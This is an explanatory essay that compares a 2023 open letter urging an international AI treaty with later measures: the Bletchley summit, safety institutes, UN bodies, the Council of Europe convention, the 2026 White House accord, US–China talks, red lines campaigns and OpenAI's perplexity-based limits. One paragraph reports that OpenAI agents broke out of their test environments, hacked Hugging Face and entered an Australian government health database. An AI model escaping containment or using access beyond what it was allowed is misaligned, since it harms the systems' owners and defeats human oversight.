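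The countries resolved to cooperate in identifying and understanding the risks, and to act on them "as appropriate". They would support a network of safety research and meet again in 2024. Each would write its own policies, which might differ according to "national circumstances". The declaration is a political statement, so no parliament had to ratify it and a country that ignored it would not break any law. It does not mention compute. It uses the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" four times, which suggests that the countries saw little need for a new institution.

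The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies went further and backed a plan to involve governments in testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This was the summit's most practical measure, but it did not include China, one of the two countries that a treaty would most need.

Some summit participants did raise ideas close to the letter's. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several "more ambitious policies", including putting companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course". Another suggestion was that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, perhaps once its capabilities passed a threshold. This resembles the safety review Bengio wanted, except that it would come before release and depend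 on capability instead of compute. At least three of the letter's signatories were at the summit, but the summary does not attribute the suggestion to anyone.

The participants left these ideas to the next summits, in South Korea and France. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further voluntary commitments. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding statement. Binding duties for developers came instead from national, state and European law.

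### The nearest counterpart to each request

The table pairs each part of *Urging an International AI Treaty* with the closest official measure in place by December 2026.

| The letter's request | Nearest official counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Global compute thresholds | Compute triggers in European, Californian and New York law | International agreement; automatic lowering |
| CERN for AI Safety | National AI safety institutes and their network | A shared laboratory |
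| Safe APIs | A UN network for building AI skills | Access to models |
| Compliance commission | A UN scientific panel | Rules to monitor and powers to inspect |
| A treaty on catastrophic risk | The Council of Europe's AI convention | Any limit on compute or capability |

**Compute thresholds.** President Biden signed the American reporting rule on the date of the group's press release, after months of drafting, so the letter cannot have caused it. The thresholds in later laws trigger obligations rather than cap compute. They would still be useful to treaty negotiators, because the largest developers now have to track their training compute and officials have had to define it in law.

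**The laboratory.** Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced one the same week. By early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues had listed similar bodies in the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official institute, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did comparable work. The British and American institutes cooperated on safety research by jointly evaluating OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

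Ten members, again without China, launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network coordinates separate national bodies. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The others would then have to trust its results. A joint laboratory with staff from every member would reduce that problem. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of the two original institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

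The other shared scientific product is the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. Bengio, who led the report, had signed the letter, but Sunak had promised an expert panel four days before the letter came out. The report assesses evidence and does not recommend policies, so a government can accept all of it and still oppose a treaty.

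**Safe APIs.** No government or international body offers other countries guaranteed access to safe models in return for restraint. The United Nations is building a network to share AI knowledge and skills, particularly with developing countries, and more than 20 states have nominated centres for it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called public investment in those countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars that private investors put into AI infrastructure in a year. Even a more generous network would not be the exchange the letter proposed, because members do not have to give anything up.

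The promise of "safe" models also faces a technical obstacle. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British institute has stated that today's evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The operator of a safe API could at most say that testers had looked for particular dangers and not found them.

**The compliance commission.** In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. The panel has 40 experts, as Guterres announced in UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. The United Nations' *AI Governance* (2026) lists Bengio as a co-chair at the July 2026 dialogue in Geneva. The panel can explain dangers to governments but has no power to enter data centres or demand companies' records.

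*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an earlier UN advisory body, discussed a stronger option, an international agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, but did not recommend creating one yet. Two of the body's 39 members, Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng, signed the letter.

### The treaty that does exist

States negotiated a binding treaty on AI during this period, but on a different subject from the treaty the letter called for. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The letter did not prompt the convention, because negotiations had started in 2022, before the letter was published. Britain and other countries welcomed the negotiators' work at Bletchley.

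Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. The convention has no compute threshold. The United States signed it under Biden. It enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

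### What the White House accord requires

The main American measure of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and reports that Trump planned a ten-person oversight board.

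Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because outside auditors may find things that a company would rather ignore. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

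Even a strict auditor would check only whether a company follows its own controls, while the letter's commission would check whether countries were keeping to common limits. Chinese developers have no obligations under the accord, and American developers can leave it.

### Does rivalry make a treaty unrealistic?

Scholefield and colleagues summarise two papers from 2024 in which researchers doubt that a treaty is feasible in the near future: *Global AI Governance*, by Huw Roberts and others, and *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick. Their reasons are competition between states, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying any agreement.

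They would strengthen what they call the regime complex, the many overlapping bodies and agreements that already deal with AI. Different groups of countries would join different initiatives. Klein and Patrick expect non-binding agreements and declarations of principle to come first, which could prepare the way for binding ones. Roberts and colleagues would add an expert body to identify common goals and help the institutions work together.

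Events have supported the first part of this argument. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He still opposed global rules on 19 November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). AI chips and export controls remained in dispute after the two leaders met there (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

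Strengthening existing bodies, the alternative to a treaty, has not had much more success. It also needs the consent of the leading powers, and the United States objects to far more than treaties. When the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A government that takes this view will resist a stronger UN panel as well as a treaty.

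The claim about speed is also weaker than it sounds, because informal cooperation can be slow too. UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up the scientific panel, an advisory group with no powers, and its experts were in place by February 2026, about 17 months later. The Council of Europe took roughly two years from its committee's first meeting to agree on a treaty text, though its task was easier than a compute treaty would be, because the obligations are general and China took no part.

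Washington and Beijing have reached some agreements on AI despite their rivalry. Four days after Trump's speech to the General Assembly, both governments announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a November dialogue on AI (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

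BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance is a small financial news site, and the phrase could mean almost anything. The article also says the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting.

These are small steps, and none limits what either country may train. But they suggest that the Trump administration objects more to global institutions than to direct deals with China. Some treaty advocates had anticipated this. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI prioritizes getting the United States and China to participate, followed by the EU, and some proposals describe a treaty between two states as more feasible in the short term. Bilge's group addressed governments worldwide,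 which made sense because AI affects everyone, but was probably a harder way to start.

### Would a framework convention work better?

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas accept the need for a treaty but recommend a framework convention that leaves the details to later protocols. They worry that separate treaties on separate AI problems would fragment international law. They also suggest rewarding members with access to markets and a share of AI's benefits, an incentive similar to the safe APIs proposed in the letter.

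Earlier environmental treaties offer both encouraging and discouraging precedents for an AI treaty. Countries signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985, before they could agree on what to ban, and added the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-destroying chemicals two years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005 and never bound the United States. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and could develop substitutes. Very few companies make advanced AI chips too, but a developer that wants the strongest model has no comparable substitute for compute.

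The Council of Europe's convention is the closest test so far. It shows that dozens of governments can agree on general duties for AI, but it was not designed to lead to compute limits, and governments have not added a protocol on them. A framework convention would let negotiations start without an agreed FLOP figure, which the letter's signatories did not have. It would only postpone the dispute over whether to set a cap or a trigger, and if the United States rejects global rules in principle, a vaguer text might not persuade it to negotiate.

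Guterres has since asked for something broadly similar. In November 2026 he urged governments to draw up, within a year, a framework open to all countries for dealing with the dangers of AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He is about to leave office after ten years, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that this is one reason the choice of successor is critical.

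### Is political will the real obstacle?

Many treaty advocates think governments could reach an agreement if they wanted one. Geoffrey Odlum made this point in 2023, as did MIRI's researchers in the July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The researchers believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. CoinGeek reported that the campaign for AI "red lines" likewise cites the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, which rivals negotiated during the Cold War.

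This explanation fits the United States well. Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He did not say that a treaty would be desirable but too hard to verify. Better inspection technology would not by itself change the mind of a government that wants to keep its lead.

China's intentions are less clear. Its leaders have repeatedly asked for international cooperation on AI, but they risk little by asking while the United States refuses. Nobody knows whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, or a limit set when American companies were ahead.

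Political will is also more closely tied to the other obstacles than the advocates suggest. A government may be unwilling because it expects its rival to cheat, and specialists still disagree about how well inspectors could detect cheating. Confidence in verification could therefore make governments more willing. This also limits the Cold War comparison, since the biological weapons treaty was easy to agree on partly because it had no inspections.

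Governments' attention can change quickly, however. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. That July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The accord and the US–China channel followed within a week. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused either, but governments acted faster than they had after any open letter.

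### What later appeals asked for

Campaigners have kept trying, usually with simpler requests. In September 2025, the signatories of the red lines call gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits, as Semafor reported in *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Tens of thousands of people signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an appeal for a conditional ban released the following month. OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal in November 2026.

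| Proposal | What it would restrict | Form | Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter, October 2023 | Training above a compute threshold | Treaty | None | FLOP, with no figure |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | The most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI | International agreement | End of 2026 | "Verifiable", with no agreed test |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | None | None |
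| OpenAI's leaders, November 2026 | How far AI may exceed human ability | Agreement between companies | None | Perplexity suggested |

The red lines call is the easiest to judge because it is the only one with a deadline. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before that deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it sought. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Guterres's proposed new deadline is almost a year later than the campaign's.

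A red line can describe the harm directly. eWeek gives the examples of an AI system that can develop chemical weapons or copy itself without human intervention. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it can copy itself, so a red line gives less warning than a compute threshold. The superintelligence statement calls for a ban more clearly than the letter does, but it is vaguer about where the ban would start.

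### A company version of the thresholds

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal on 30 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits that would change over time. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is a trigger in the letter's terms, and it is close to what Bengio asked for in 2023. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

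They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options.

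This would avoid the hardest part of maintaining the letter's proposal, which is lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve. Perplexity already reflects those improvements, because a model that scores 8 is treated the same even if it was trained with a tenth of the compute. Developers can also estimate perplexity fairly well before a large training run by extrapolating from smaller ones, so it would still provide some of the early warning that compute does.

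The measure is much less useful for what happens after pre-training. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking time can both make a model far better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

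An agreement between companies could start much sooner than a treaty, since no legislature would have to ratify it. It would also need less inspection if the companies trusted one another, though they may not. It would not bind companies that stayed out or governments that train their own models. Competition authorities might object, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law even when their reasons are good.
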